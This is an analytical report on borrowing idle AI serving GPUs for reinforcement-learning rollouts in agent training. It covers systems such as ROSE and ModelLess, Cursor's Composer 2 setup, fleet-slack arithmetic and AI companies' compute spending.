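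| Method | Wait for first token | Time per later token | Time for rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency target | 500 / 1,000 ms | 150 / 450 ms | – |
| Users only (ServerlessLLM) | 315 / 716 ms | 118 / 313 ms | – |
| Switching (ServerlessLLM) | 1,166 / 2,426 ms | 136 / 565 ms | 652 / 1,162 s |
| Sharing (Prism) | 973 / 1,625 ms | 115 / 352 ms | 732 / 1,301 s |
| ROSE | 338 / 838 ms | 136 / 398 ms | 496 / 960 s |

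With switching, users waited more than twice the target time for a first token, while ROSE met every target. Rollouts also took 21 to 31% longer than with ROSE, because the rollout model had to be reloaded after each burst.

A system can meet its target and still make users wait longer. ROSE's wait for the first token was 7 to 17% longer than in the users-only row, and its time per later token was 16 to 27% longer. Some of this difference may come from the different serving software.

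The targets were also loose. A limit of 450 milliseconds per token allows replies as slow as about two tokens per second. DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens per second on average in February 2025 (Wenxuecity, 2025), or under 50 milliseconds per token. Gao and colleagues mention 50 milliseconds as an example of a serving target. Their figures describe the slowest 1% of tokens or requests, so a typical user would have had faster service than the figures suggest. Even so, a company that promises fast replies would have less room for rollouts than ROSE had in these tests.

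Heavier traffic also brought ROSE close to its limits. Doubling the density of users' requests lengthened rollouts by only 15% for the smaller model and 3% for the larger. But in the smaller model's test, the time per token after the first reached 150.1 milliseconds, slightly over the target. The experiments therefore don't show how ROSE would perform on a much busier fleet.

### How much faster training became

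ROSE's training throughput was 1.3 to 3.3 times that of ROLL, the same system without borrowed GPUs. With ordinary GRPO, the average gain was 1.31 times for Qwen3-8B and 1.46 times for Qwen3-32B. The gains rose to 1.42 and 3.31 times when the system kept sampling until it had enough groups with mixed rewards, because this method produces sudden surges of rollouts that a fixed set of GPUs handles badly. Compared with AReaL, which generates rollouts and trains at the same time, the gains were 1.44 and 2.69 times.

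These figures mostly measure the value of extra hardware. For the smaller model, ROSE could add up to 16 borrowed GPUs to the 16 that both systems had. For the larger model, it could add up to 64 to the 48 that both had. Under ordinary GRPO, the larger run had access to up to 2.3 times as many GPUs and trained 1.46 times as fast. That is still worthwhile if the extra GPUs would otherwise be idle, but a borrowed GPU is worth less than a dedicated one.

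In a separate test, Gao and colleagues measured how quickly the benefit falls off. They gave Qwen3-8B eight dedicated GPUs for rollouts and varied the number of borrowed ones.

| Borrowed GPUs | Speedup of rollouts | Speedup if borrowed GPUs were as good as the run's own and work divided perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.26 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 | 1.45 times | 2 times |
| 16 | 1.69 times | 3 times |

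Sharing GPUs with users explains only part of the shortfall. In a *PEARL* test on software tasks, increasing the number of GPUs dedicated to rollouts from 16 to 24 cut rollout time by only 10.3%. The batch size stayed the same, so each GPU had fewer rollouts to decode together. A larger batch would make better use of the extra GPUs, if the trainer can use one.

Gao and colleagues also compared ROSE with their own extended version of RLBoost, whose rollouts took 1.20 to 1.26 times as long as ROSE's. Replacing lost spot instances took up about 7% of that system's GPU time, while ROSE lost less than 1%. The conditions somewhat favored ROSE, because the team chose a two-hour stretch in which the supply of spot instances was especially unstable, and in the larger test ROSE could borrow twice as many GPUs as were ever available on the spot market.

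In the ROSE experiments, 64 GPUs served recorded traffic rather than live users. The models had at most 32 billion weights, and the agents played FrozenLake or did household tasks in text. It is harder to predict how ROSE would behave with models thirty times larger, mainly because of memory.

### When the second model doesn't fit

Shi, Wu and colleagues at Ant Group, who built a system for sharing GPUs among many models, object in *ModelLess* (2026) that keeping two large models on the same GPUs leaves less memory for users' KV caches. Their example is a version of GLM-5.2 that takes up 373 GB. Spread over eight GPUs with 141 GB each, it would use about 47 GB per GPU, or a third of the memory, before generating anything. The server could then hold fewer conversations, or only shorter ones.

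For the trillion-weight model used as an example earlier, the problem is worse. One copy nearly fills eight H200s, so a second doesn't fit at all. Starting RL from the same model that users talk to doesn't help, because each update changes the weights and the rollouts need their own copy. (Training only a small adapter would avoid this, since both could use the same base weights.)

The objection is less serious if the operator spreads each copy of the users' model across many chips. With one copy spread over a whole rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, a second 1 TB model would take up only about 5% of the memory. Neither team tested such an arrangement; they ran each copy of a model on at most eight GPUs.

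Shi and colleagues instead give the borrower the whole group of GPUs and make the switch much faster than usual. When a model has received no requests for some time, such as 60 seconds, it goes to sleep. Its weights move to the server's ordinary memory, and its software stays ready to run. Another model can then use the GPUs. For GLM-5.2 on eight GPUs, going to sleep takes about 1 second and waking takes 3 to 4 seconds, compared with more than 4 minutes for a normal start. The sleeping weights need a lot of ordinary memory. In their test, the models and caches took up about 1.5 TB of the server's 2 TB.

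A user whose request wakes a sleeping model has to wait for the borrowing job to be cleared and the model's weights to be reloaded. In a four-hour test on one server with 336 recorded requests, half of the requests got a first token within 0.18 seconds, but about 12% took more than 2 seconds. The 99th percentile was 10 seconds, far beyond the targets in ROSE's tests. A company might accept such waits for a rarely used model, but probably not for its main chatbot.

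The borrowed servers in that test ran batch work, not rollouts. Shi and colleagues can pause batch requests and resume them later, but they don't want to pause rollouts because the trainer might sit idle. Their design reserves a minimum number of servers for each training run and lets users take back only those above it. Interrupted rollouts then move to another server, much as in RLBoost. From a simulation, they estimate that these moves would waste 1.5 to 6% of the borrowed GPU time if earlier text remains in a cache, and 14 to 33% if it doesn't. They have not yet tested the rollout part with a real trainer.

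In a week of requests to 223 models on 1,100 H20 GPUs, 38% of the GPU time was available to lend with a 60-second threshold. This assumes a loose promise to users that the median wait stays short and at most 0.5% of requests wait more than 90 seconds. If wake-ups may delay no more than 1% of requests to each model, only about 15% is available. The switch must also be fast, because a 4-minute restart reduces the share available under the loose promise to less than 8%.

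These percentages are upper limits, since the calculation assumes that a borrower always has work and that GPUs become free in convenient groups. They also come from unpopular models. The study included only models that received no more than one request every 20 seconds on a particular day, although some became busier later. A popular chatbot is never quiet for a whole minute. Its operator could still free servers by packing conversations onto fewer of them, as ModelLess also does, but then a burst of requests has to wait for the empty servers to wake up.

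The study found another 3,000 or so idle GPUs assigned to models with no traffic, which the company kept running for later tests or in case it had to go back to an older version. Shi and colleagues left these GPUs out of their percentages because automatic health checks kept waking the models. A company with many such GPUs could lend them without affecting any user.

### Is a large fleet really 81% idle?

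Gao and colleagues motivate ROSE with a test in which they replayed a day of production requests on eight H800 GPUs. The GPUs used only 18.9% of their computing capacity and 14.3% of their memory. This does not mean that four-fifths of a serving fleet is free for training.

One reason for doubt is the small number of GPUs. A small fleet needs a relatively large burst reserve because random ups and downs matter more when there are few requests. Dorsey and Kafonek use a rule from the study of telephone exchanges to estimate the number of servers needed:

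$$N \approx R + \beta\sqrt{R}$$

Here $R$ is the number of servers that the average load would keep busy, and $\beta$ sets the safety margin. The margin grows only with the square root of the load, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as the fleet grows. They give a safe level of use of about 70% for 4 GPUs and more than 95% for 400. Setting $\beta$ = 0.72 matches the 4-GPU figure and gives the rest of the table.

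| GPUs serving one model | Safe level of use | Burst reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 30% |
| 8 | 78% | 22% |
| 40 | 89% | 11% |
| 400 | 96% | 4% |
| 4,000 | 99% | 1% |

By this rule, eight GPUs could be 78% busy, about four times the level Gao and colleagues measured, so the small size of their test can't fully explain the low figure. It is low partly because they averaged over a whole day, including the quietest hours. It also depends on how much traffic they chose to send to those eight GPUs, so it is weak evidence of how busy companies keep their own.

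Low use of a GPU's computing units also doesn't mean that the GPU has time to spare. The units are mostly idle during decode, even though the GPU may be unable to take more users without missing a latency target. ROSE lets only one model compute at a time, so it can't use the idle units while a user's token is being decoded. It can use the GPU only when no user's request needs it.

The sharp bursts in the Microsoft record may not appear in a large fleet either. A service that averages one request per second will by chance get four or more in a single second during almost any five-minute period. One that averages 1,000 per second will usually stay below 1,100. Large fleets still have surges that don't average out, such as when a news event sends many people to the chatbot at once or another site fails. The square-root rule doesn't account for these surges because it assumes that requests arrive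 independently, so a careful operator would keep more in reserve than the 1 to 4% in the table.

The reserve also grows when a company splits its GPUs among more models. A company that serves one model on 400 GPUs needs a reserve of about 4%, but if it divides them among ten equally busy models, with 40 GPUs each, the reserve rises to 11%. ROSE and ModelLess are therefore most useful to a company with many models and modest traffic for each. A company that runs most of its traffic through one or two large models would probably gain little from borrowing its burst reserve, and doing so risks slowing the chatbot for users.

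The daily trough in demand does not shrink as the number of users grows, because users in the same part of the world go to bed at about the same time. DeepSeek had more than 2,200 GPUs serving users at its peak and still freed an average of 18% of them. Serving several continents from the same fleet would make the trough shallower, though Runway still had one with customers around the world.

The idle time that ROSE found also overlaps with the nightly trough. ROSE's tests kept the number of serving GPUs fixed all day, so the quiet night hours counted as spare capacity. A company that already lends out servers every evening would leave ROSE much less to use. For a large chatbot, lending whole servers at night is the better place to start, with rollouts that can move if a server has to go back to the chatbot early.

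## Supplying the trainer, the environments and the right cluster size

A company that lends out serving machines every night has rollout servers but still needs a training system. According to NVIDIA's guide to Dynamo, its serving software, Dynamo can route requests, work around failed servers and load new weights. The training software has to provide the trainer, the environments and the rewards, and decide which rollouts are fresh enough to use. Even then, a single training run can use only a limited number of rollout servers.

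### How many chips the trainer needs

The trainer should process rollouts about as fast as the servers produce them. If both use the same type of chip, the earlier chip-hours formula implies $3f(u_g/u_t)$ trainer chips for each rollout chip. With the illustrative values of 40% of tokens used ($f$), 5% of peak for generation ($u_g$) and 30% of peak for training ($u_t$), the ratio is 0.2. A site with 1,000 chips would use about 167 for the trainer and 833 for rollouts.

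Better inference software raises the share of chips the trainer needs. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Cursor's coding agent Composer 2, says training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as generation. At the extreme, if both ran equally efficiently and the trainer used every token, the trainer would need three-quarters of the chips. Cassano calls it a myth that RL needs far more inference than training, and attributes that impression to poorly optimized open-source software. Cursor's own run doesn't seem to have reached that three-quarters share. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says Cursor could use more precise arithmetic in the backward pass because that pass did not limit the speed of the whole system.

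Memory sets a minimum size for the trainer. Without offloading, the trillion-weight example model needs at least 114 H200s to hold its training state. At a ratio of 0.2 trainer chips per rollout chip, it would take about 570 rollout chips to keep those H200s busy. A site with only a few hundred chips could still host the trainer, but the trainer would be idle part of the time unless other sites also sent it rollouts.

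### Which sites can host it

The trainer needs a fast network between machines, and some serving sites already have one. In the ROSE experiments by Gao and colleagues, the serving and training clusters both had 400 Gbps InfiniBand, a type of network common in training clusters. DeepSeek switched its serving machines from inference to research and training each night, which suggests that their network was good enough for both.

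Newer hardware depends less on the network between machines. One rack of 72 Rubin GPUs can hold the example model's training data, with about 4.7 TB left for activations. An older rack of 72 GB200 GPUs can perform 3.6 × 10¹⁷ 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* At 30% of that rate, the arithmetic for an update with 512 rollouts of 50,000 tokens each would take about 71 seconds, or roughly twice as long at 16 bits. A serving site with a few such racks could therefore host a trainer even if the network between its racks is ordinary.

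A site of eight-GPU servers on ordinary networking is much less suitable for the trainer, because moving weights and gradients could take 20 minutes per update, as calculated earlier. It can still generate rollouts for a trainer elsewhere. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which ran rollouts for Composer 2, said that a training cluster twice the size of Cursor's would have been much harder to find. It is easier to find room for inference, because it can run on small groups of GPUs of different types and generations.

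The trainer's chips also have to stay available. Suppose the operator takes back each server at random, once an hour on average. A trainer on 114 H200s occupies 15 servers, so it would lose one every four minutes, about the time the arithmetic for one update takes. Unlike a group of rollout servers, the trainer has to pause until a replacement is available. It therefore belongs on machines set aside for the whole run, or at least the whole night.

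### Splitting the trainer across sites

If no site is large enough, a company could try to spread the trainer over several. Epoch AI examined a much harder case, pretraining a model with 72 trillion weights on 10 gigawatts of computing power. In its plan, data centers near 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States would be connected by 4,800 km of optical fiber and share the work by data parallelism.

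The calculation starts from the critical batch size, beyond which the returns to larger batches fall sharply. Epoch AI estimates it at 1.1 billion tokens for this run, extrapolating from published research. The run would need about 1.8 million updates, so finishing in 100 days leaves under 5 seconds for each. The sites have to exchange gradients within a quarter of a second to lengthen training by no more than 5%.

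Light needs only 24 milliseconds of that quarter-second to travel through the fiber. Moving the gradients takes most of the time, about 190 milliseconds at 6 million Gbps between neighboring sites. That bandwidth is 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, yet Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers. Epoch AI leaves out some amplifier costs, which it considers small, and assumes that a company can get permits for a network that crosses many states.

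An RL trainer needs far less bandwidth because it makes fewer updates. The trillion-weight model's gradients take up 2 TB at 16 bits. If the trainer is split between two sites, updates every 5 minutes and can spend 5% of that time exchanging gradients, it needs a link of about 1,070 Gbps. A 200 Gbps link would take 80 seconds, lengthening each step by up to 27%, and a 20 Gbps link would take over 13 minutes. Sparse updates don't reduce this traffic, because most weight changes disappear only when the weights are rounded, after the trainer has combined the gradients and adjusted its precise copy of the weights.

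A company can therefore split the trainer across sites with dedicated fiber, but it usually doesn't need to for agent training if it can send rollouts between sites instead. Epoch AI describes RL rollouts as easier to spread out than pretraining, and expects companies to prefer large single sites while they can get enough power for them.

### A separate machine for every rollout

Each rollout needs at least one isolated environment. An agent that repairs software installs packages, edits files and runs programs, and each action depends on the state that earlier ones left. Two rollouts on the same machine could overwrite each other's files. Attempts at the same task also have to start from identical conditions, or their rewards aren't comparable. The agent may also damage the machine by accident. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that creates a million files and exhausts the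 memory.

The environments don't have to be near the GPUs. In ROSE, they ran on a separate cluster of ordinary processors. The messages between an agent and its environment are small, so distance mainly adds delay. If the round trip to another continent adds 0.1 seconds to each of 51 tool calls, a 20-minute rollout takes only about 5 seconds longer.

The number of environments in use equals the number of rollouts started per second times the duration of each in seconds. In the trillion-weight example, suppose the trainer uses 512 rollouts every 5 minutes and the company discards 60% of those it starts. The company must then start 1,280 every 5 minutes, or just over 4 per second. If each lasts 20 minutes, about 5,100 environments are in use at once, or fewer if the company stops the discarded rollouts early. With 2 processor cores and 4 GB of memory each, 5,100 environments would need about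 10,000 cores and 20 TB of memory. A company that runs only a chatbot may not have a system like this, but one whose product gives each user's agent a virtual machine already has something similar.

Chen and colleagues ran short of environments while training Qwen3-235B Instruct on GB300s. They tried between 96 and 960 simultaneous rollouts, using virtual machines from the cloud company Modal. At 960, some environments failed to start and others took up to an hour. In synchronous training, one such delay can hold up a whole step. Going back to 96 avoided the problem but left only 4 rollouts for each of the 24 rollout GPUs, which was inefficient. Later stages of the run used 256 and 360 simultaneous rollouts.

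The cause was a resource limit on their account. After Modal raised it, they confirmed that large numbers of environments ran reliably. The test shows that a quota on ordinary processors can leave expensive GPUs underused, but it doesn't reveal a technical ceiling near 960. Chen and colleagues had similar trouble with Prime Intellect's environments, where abandoned virtual machines used up their quota and some errors appeared only late in a run. A company planning to borrow hundreds of servers should first test its environments at full load.

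Borrowed servers also make environments harder to manage. If 100 servers with 16 rollouts each go back to users in the morning, the company has to keep 1,600 environments running, save their state or abandon the work. In one run, Chen and colleagues paused slow rollouts and resumed them after the model had changed. They had no way to recover an environment that failed during the pause, so they counted those rollouts as failures. In resumed rollouts, the new model also had to continue from half-finished edits that it might never have made itself. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the run's low success rate, but they did not test it separately.

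### When more servers stop helping synchronous training

In synchronous training, a step lasts at least as long as its slowest rollout, however many servers the company adds. In Gao and colleagues' measurements, extra GPUs cut the time from 607 to 435 seconds, a reduction of only 28%. In their profiles, three-quarters of the rollouts finished within the first 30% of the rollout stage. For the rest of the stage, the GPUs were working on the remaining quarter or waiting.

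A simple model describes this. Let $F$ be the part of the rollout time that more GPUs can't shorten, $W$ the work that they can share, and $n$ the number of GPUs. Then

$$\text{rollout time} = F + \frac{W}{n}$$

ROSE's test with borrowed GPUs fits this formula closely. If the time with the run's own 8 GPUs is set to 1, the three measured speedups all give an $F$ of about 0.38. The last three rows of the table are extrapolated from the formula.

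| Borrowed GPUs added to the first 8 | Measured speedup | Speedup from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.26 times | 1.26 times |
| 8 | 1.45 times | 1.45 times |
| 16 | 1.69 times | 1.70 times |
| 32 | – | 1.98 times |
| 64 | – | 2.23 times |
| No limit | – | 2.63 times |

The first 16 borrowed GPUs make rollouts 1.7 times as fast, but another 48 would raise that only to 2.2 times. The limit varies by workload, and for the PEARL test on software tasks, the same calculation gives a maximum speedup of about 1.4 times over the original 16 GPUs. Both estimates rest on very few measurements, so they are better for judging when to stop adding servers than for predicting an exact speed.

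A company can use more servers by enlarging the batch. In ROSE's profile of Qwen3-8B, a GPU's throughput rose until it was handling about 16 rollouts at once, then leveled off. A batch of 256 rollouts therefore fills 16 GPUs, and a batch of 1,024 would fill 64. The larger step takes about as long but gives the trainer four times as much data. How much the model gains from the extra data depends on the task, and returns eventually diminish, as they do in pretraining. Epoch AI's figure for the critical batch size doesn't apply to RL, where the reward for a whole rollout may be a single number.

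### When slow rollouts come back too old

Asynchronous training removes the wait for the slowest rollout, but that rollout then returns stale. Chen and colleagues' slowest reported rollout took 7,500 seconds. If the trainer made an update every 300 seconds, the weights that began this rollout would be 25 updates old when it finished. That is well beyond the limit of 16 that Chen and colleagues set in other runs. With updates every 900 seconds, the rollout would be only about 8 updates old. (Cursor's steps took between 300 and 900 seconds.)

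Adding rollout servers can make rollouts staler, because the trainer receives full batches sooner and updates more often. To keep a 7,500-second rollout within 16 updates, the trainer must take at least 469 seconds per update. At 300 seconds per update, for example, the company has to discard every rollout longer than 80 minutes, so the model never learns from its longest tasks.

This puts a limit on the number of rollouts that one run can have in progress. Let $B$ be the number of rollouts per update, $S$ the staleness limit, $\bar{L}$ the average length of a rollout and $L_{\max}$ the longest length that the company wants to keep. If the trainer uses every rollout, then

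$$\text{rollouts in progress} \le B \, S \, \frac{\bar{L}}{L_{\max}}$$

With 512 rollouts per update, a limit of 16, and rollouts that take 1,500 seconds on average and 7,500 at most, the run can use about 1,640 rollouts at once. At 16 rollouts per eight-GPU server, that is about 100 servers, or 820 GPUs. Doubling the batch doubles the number of servers the run can use, as does discarding half of the finished rollouts, for example because every attempt in their group earned the same reward. A company with many more servers than one run can use could train several models at once.

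In-flight updates only partly avoid the limit. Chen and colleagues distinguish between the staleness of a whole rollout, measured from its start, and the staleness of each token. Even if the newest tokens are fresh, the first tokens of a 7,500-second rollout are 25 updates old when it ends.

### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Cursor, which makes a code editor, had to solve nearly all of these problems to train Composer 2. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active. It pretrained the model further, mostly on code, then trained all the weights with asynchronous RL on tasks that imitate real sessions in its editor. The job used GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors in four.

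One cluster ran the trainer. Fireworks AI, which sells inference, generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. When few people were using Composer 1.5, the previous model, Cursor also moved some of that model's GPUs to generating rollouts for Composer 2. This is direct evidence that GPUs used for serving can help train a trillion-weight agent, although Cassano did not say how many GPUs Cursor moved or how much time this saved.

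After every training step, each part of the trainer compared its weights with its previous upload and sent the compressed changes to S3, Amazon's ordinary cloud storage service. Each rollout cluster downloaded the changes and rebuilt the full weights, so it needed no direct connection to the trainer. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the changes came to a few gigabytes per step. In the interview, Dzhulgakov gave a rougher estimate of a twentieth of the full model, which would be about 50 GB.

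Dzhulgakov said delivery usually took less than a minute and at worst a few minutes. The servers paused for perhaps 30 seconds to switch weights, which is 10% of a 5-minute step but 3% of a 15-minute one. They could switch in the middle of a rollout. They also recorded which experts handled each token, to reduce the mismatch with the trainer.

Cursor ran its environments on Anyrun, the platform that also runs its Cloud Agents product. Each environment was a separate virtual machine with a full set of development tools, including a browser. One Anyrun cluster can manage hundreds of thousands of these machines and start more than 500 per second, so the 1,280 starts in the earlier example would take under 3 seconds. This speed matters in training because many rollouts begin at once. An environment uses much more processing power and memory while starting than later, so Anyrun places new machines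 according to the current load on each server. A filter on internet traffic limits what an agent can affect outside its machine.

Cursor expected parts of the system to fail. The trainer checked the health of its machines and kept spares running so that training could continue after a hardware fault. The inference and environment services had partial or complete outages several times without ending the training job. Cursor also saved the state of unfinished rollouts, including the memory of their virtual machines, and stored finished groups with the version of the weights that produced them, so the trainer could reuse this work after a restart.

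| Part of the system | What serving or ordinary cloud infrastructure supplied | What Cursor and Fireworks added for training |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer | – | A dedicated cluster, low-precision training code and spare machines |
| Rollout generation | Fireworks AI's inference clusters and idle Composer 1.5 GPUs | Records of expert choices and weight changes during rollouts |
| Environments | The Cloud Agents platform | Saved rollouts and a scheduler that routes requests across clusters |
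| Tools for the agent | A separate copy of Cursor's production backend | Stricter checks and a different choice of tools for some tasks |
| Weight transfer | Ordinary cloud storage | Compression, and software to rebuild and load the weights |

Cursor could therefore reuse a lot of what it already had or could rent, and Fireworks AI stresses that Cursor didn't have to build its own inference system. But this depended on Cursor's business, since an operator of a plain chatbot would have the inference clusters but probably not the virtual machines or tools that its agents need to practice with.

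The finished model scored 61.3% on Cursor's internal coding benchmark, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. Both the extra pretraining and RL contributed to this gain, so it doesn't measure how much the scattered rollout servers added. But it shows that training in this arrangement can produce a much better agent.

Cognition built a similar system for its coding model SWE-1.7. NVIDIA reports that Dynamo routed rollouts across several clusters and moved requests to other servers when one failed. The program note for CoreWeave's conference talk *Training Cognition SWE-1.7* (2026) describes separating training from inference and sending compressed weight updates between data centers, and mentions frequent hardware failures. Neither source says whether Cognition's rollout servers had previously served users.

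Borrowed and rented inference did not give Cursor all the computing power it wanted. In a later announcement, Cursor wrote that compute had been its bottleneck and that it would train on Colossus, xAI's very large cluster. By May 2026 it was working on a much larger model with ten times as much total compute, according to *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (The Indian Express, 2026). Because Cursor is training that model from scratch, including full pretraining, the move to Colossus is only weak evidence that it had run out of useful places to generate rollouts.

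## Estimating how much agent training a serving fleet adds

A fleet of 10,000 chips makes a convenient example for estimating how much training a company could get from its idle hours. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- All 10,000 chips are of the same type, can run rollouts, and answer users at the busiest hour.
- Users need 18.4% fewer chips on average than at the peak, as on DeepSeek's measured day.
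- All of that slack falls in one eight-hour night, and the company lends out none of its burst reserve.
- Each server loses two hours of the night to leaving service and returning, the slow end of Runway's range.
- The training run needs one trainer chip for every three rollout chips. The trainer's chips are the same type and come from outside the serving fleet.
- New weights arrive on time, and the company has enough environments and suitable tasks.

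The slack averages 1,840 chips, or 44,160 chip-hours a day. Concentrated in eight hours, it comes to 5,520 chips, and each of them does six hours of useful work. The fleet therefore supplies about 33,000 chip-hours of rollouts a day. In symbols,

$$H = 24\,N s\left(1 - \frac{c}{w}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of chips in the fleet, $s$ the average slack, $w$ the length of the night in hours and $c$ the hours lost to switching.

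The night shift also needs 1,840 trainer chips, a number that matches the average slack only by coincidence. If those chips had no other work, they would sit idle for 18 hours a day and waste 33,120 chip-hours, as many as the company gained by borrowing. So the plan makes sense only if those chips can be used during the day for something else, such as pretraining experiments or another RL run with its own rollout servers.

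A company could instead run the trainer on some of the borrowed chips, if one of its sites has a fast enough network. That would leave 4,140 chips for rollouts and cut the supply to about 25,000 chip-hours. If a run's trainer is already idle at times for lack of work, as in the GLM-5 run, borrowed servers could speed up the run without extra trainer chips.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

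| Assumption changed | Rollout chip-hours per day | Trainer chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33,120 | 1,840 |
| Slack of 10% | 18,000 | 1,000 |
| Slack of 30% | 54,000 | 3,000 |
| Switching takes 40 minutes | 40,480 | 1,840 |
| Switching takes no time | 44,160 | 1,840 |
| One rollout chip per trainer chip | 33,120 | 5,520 |
| Five rollout chips per trainer chip | 33,120 | 1,104 |

Slack has the largest effect on what the fleet can supply. Going from 10% to 30% triples the supply, while even instant switching adds only a third. (The 41% in the Microsoft record wouldn't fit into eight hours at all, since it would take 12,300 chips. Over a twelve-hour night it would supply 82,000 chip-hours.)

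The ratio of trainer chips to rollout chips can limit how much of the supply the company can use, though it doesn't change the supply. Suppose the company sets aside 1,840 trainer chips and then finds that its run needs one trainer chip for every rollout chip. The trainer could keep up with only a third of the borrowed chips, and the gain would fall to about 11,000 chip-hours. With a trainer of fixed size, a wrong guess about the ratio can matter more than a wrong guess about the slack. Switching time matters least in either case.

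For the trillion-weight model, an eight-GPU server handles 16 rollouts at once, and each takes 25 minutes on average. The borrowed servers would finish about 159,000 rollouts a night. If the company discards 60% of them and uses 512 per update, it gets about 124 updates. The borrowed servers can hold 11,040 rollouts at once, but a single run with a staleness limit of 16 and rollouts of up to 7,500 seconds could have only about 4,100 in progress. To use all the servers, the company would need two or three runs side by side, or much larger batches.

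### How AI companies divide their compute

Whether 33,000 chip-hours a day is a lot depends on how much compute the company already uses for research. Anthropic disclosed its computing costs in October 2026 in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion (27%) on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The outlet estimates that serving free users cost at most another $640 million, which leaves at least 66% for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

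OpenAI's accounts are harder to interpret. According to Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, the company spent $19.18 billion on research and development that year and $7.5 billion on the cost of revenue, which is probably mostly inference. The research figure includes salaries and other expenses, but $10.59 billion of it went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing at the time. OpenAI forecast that it would spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, nearly $440 billion of it on training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

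The last column below shows how much research compute each company would gain by using serving chips that are idle at night. It uses the example's slack and switching loss, which leave 13.8% of the serving fleet available. It assumes that spending is proportional to chips and that the companies aren't already using the idle time.

| Company and period | Serving users | Training and research | Gain from idle nights |
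|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | up to $3.0 billion | at least $5.9 billion | up to 7% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $7.5 billion | $10.6–19.2 billion | 5–10% |
| OpenAI, forecast through 2030 | about $225 billion | nearly $440 billion | 7% |

The gain is small because these companies spend much more on research than on serving. It would be larger at a company with many users and little research. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, that roughly half of the AI industry's compute spending goes to inference. If all of that inference served users, the gain from using idle servers at night would be 14%. But some of it may be rollouts, which are also inference.

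Some of the gain may also be in use already. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides it. If it already moves idle servers to research at night, the 66% includes those servers.

All these percentages compare the borrowed chips with research as a whole, but agent training is only part of research, and neither company publishes agent training's share. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes a manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data to several labs, as saying that more than half of its training work involves RL. That figure covers one supplier's work and doesn't measure chip use. If agent training took a quarter of research compute, a 7% gain in research compute would be a 28% gain in agent training, provided that the company used every borrowed hour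 for agent training.

### What a borrowed hour costs

Patel and AJ called idle serving chips effectively free because the company has to pay for them anyway. Anthropic's contracts support this. It has agreed to spend about $250 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

The main extra cost of using an idle chip is electricity. Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, has over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of capacity, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a GPU at full power for an hour costs 11 cents. The extra cost is lower than that because an idle GPU would still draw some power.

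Moving a server between production and research can take more work if the two use different inference systems, because the lab has more software to rebuild. Patel and AJ report that OpenAI merged its research and applied-research inference teams, and that Anthropic and Google also reorganized theirs, because RL now depends heavily on fast inference.

An hour that costs little to use can still be valuable to someone else. The opportunity cost of a rollout is what the chip would have earned in its best other use, and rental prices give a rough measure. SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic about 325,000 GPUs for $1.25 billion a month and Google about 110,000 for $920 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*. These prices work out to about $5.30 and $11.50 per GPU-hour. (Newer chips might explain the higher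 price, but Quiroz-Gutierrez doesn't give the models.)

At $5.30 per chip-hour, the borrowed time in the example would be worth about $175,000 a night, or $64 million a year. A company probably couldn't sell it for that much, because the buyer would get the chips for only six hours and might lose them early. At the earlier H100 spot price of $2.66, the time is worth about $88,000 a night. Rollouts are the better use if the improvement to the agent is worth more than that, which a company can judge only from its own training results.

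### Will users take the spare hours?

The opposite view is that a popular model soon has no spare hours. There is good evidence that compute was scarce in the first half of 2026. Anthropic said in its S-1 that customer demand consistently exceeded its compute. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* reports Amodei saying that the company had planned to grow about tenfold in 2026 but was growing at a pace that would make it 80 times bigger. OpenAI had to buy expensive compute at short notice in 2025 because demand exceeded its forecasts.

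Companies can also steer users toward the quiet hours. Alderson (2026) writes in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* that Anthropic made use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time count more heavily against subscribers' limits, to move work to times when it had more capacity. DeepSeek's night discounts have the same effect. But these measures also confirm that demand was uneven, even at a company short of chips, since there would otherwise be no quiet hours to fill.

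Agents might flatten demand further, because a user can start a long job in the evening and collect the result in the morning. There is little evidence for this. Anthropic says the average developer using Claude Code, its coding agent, spends at least 20 hours a week with it, but that figure doesn't show when the work happens. If most of those hours fall in the working day, coding agents could make the peak sharper.

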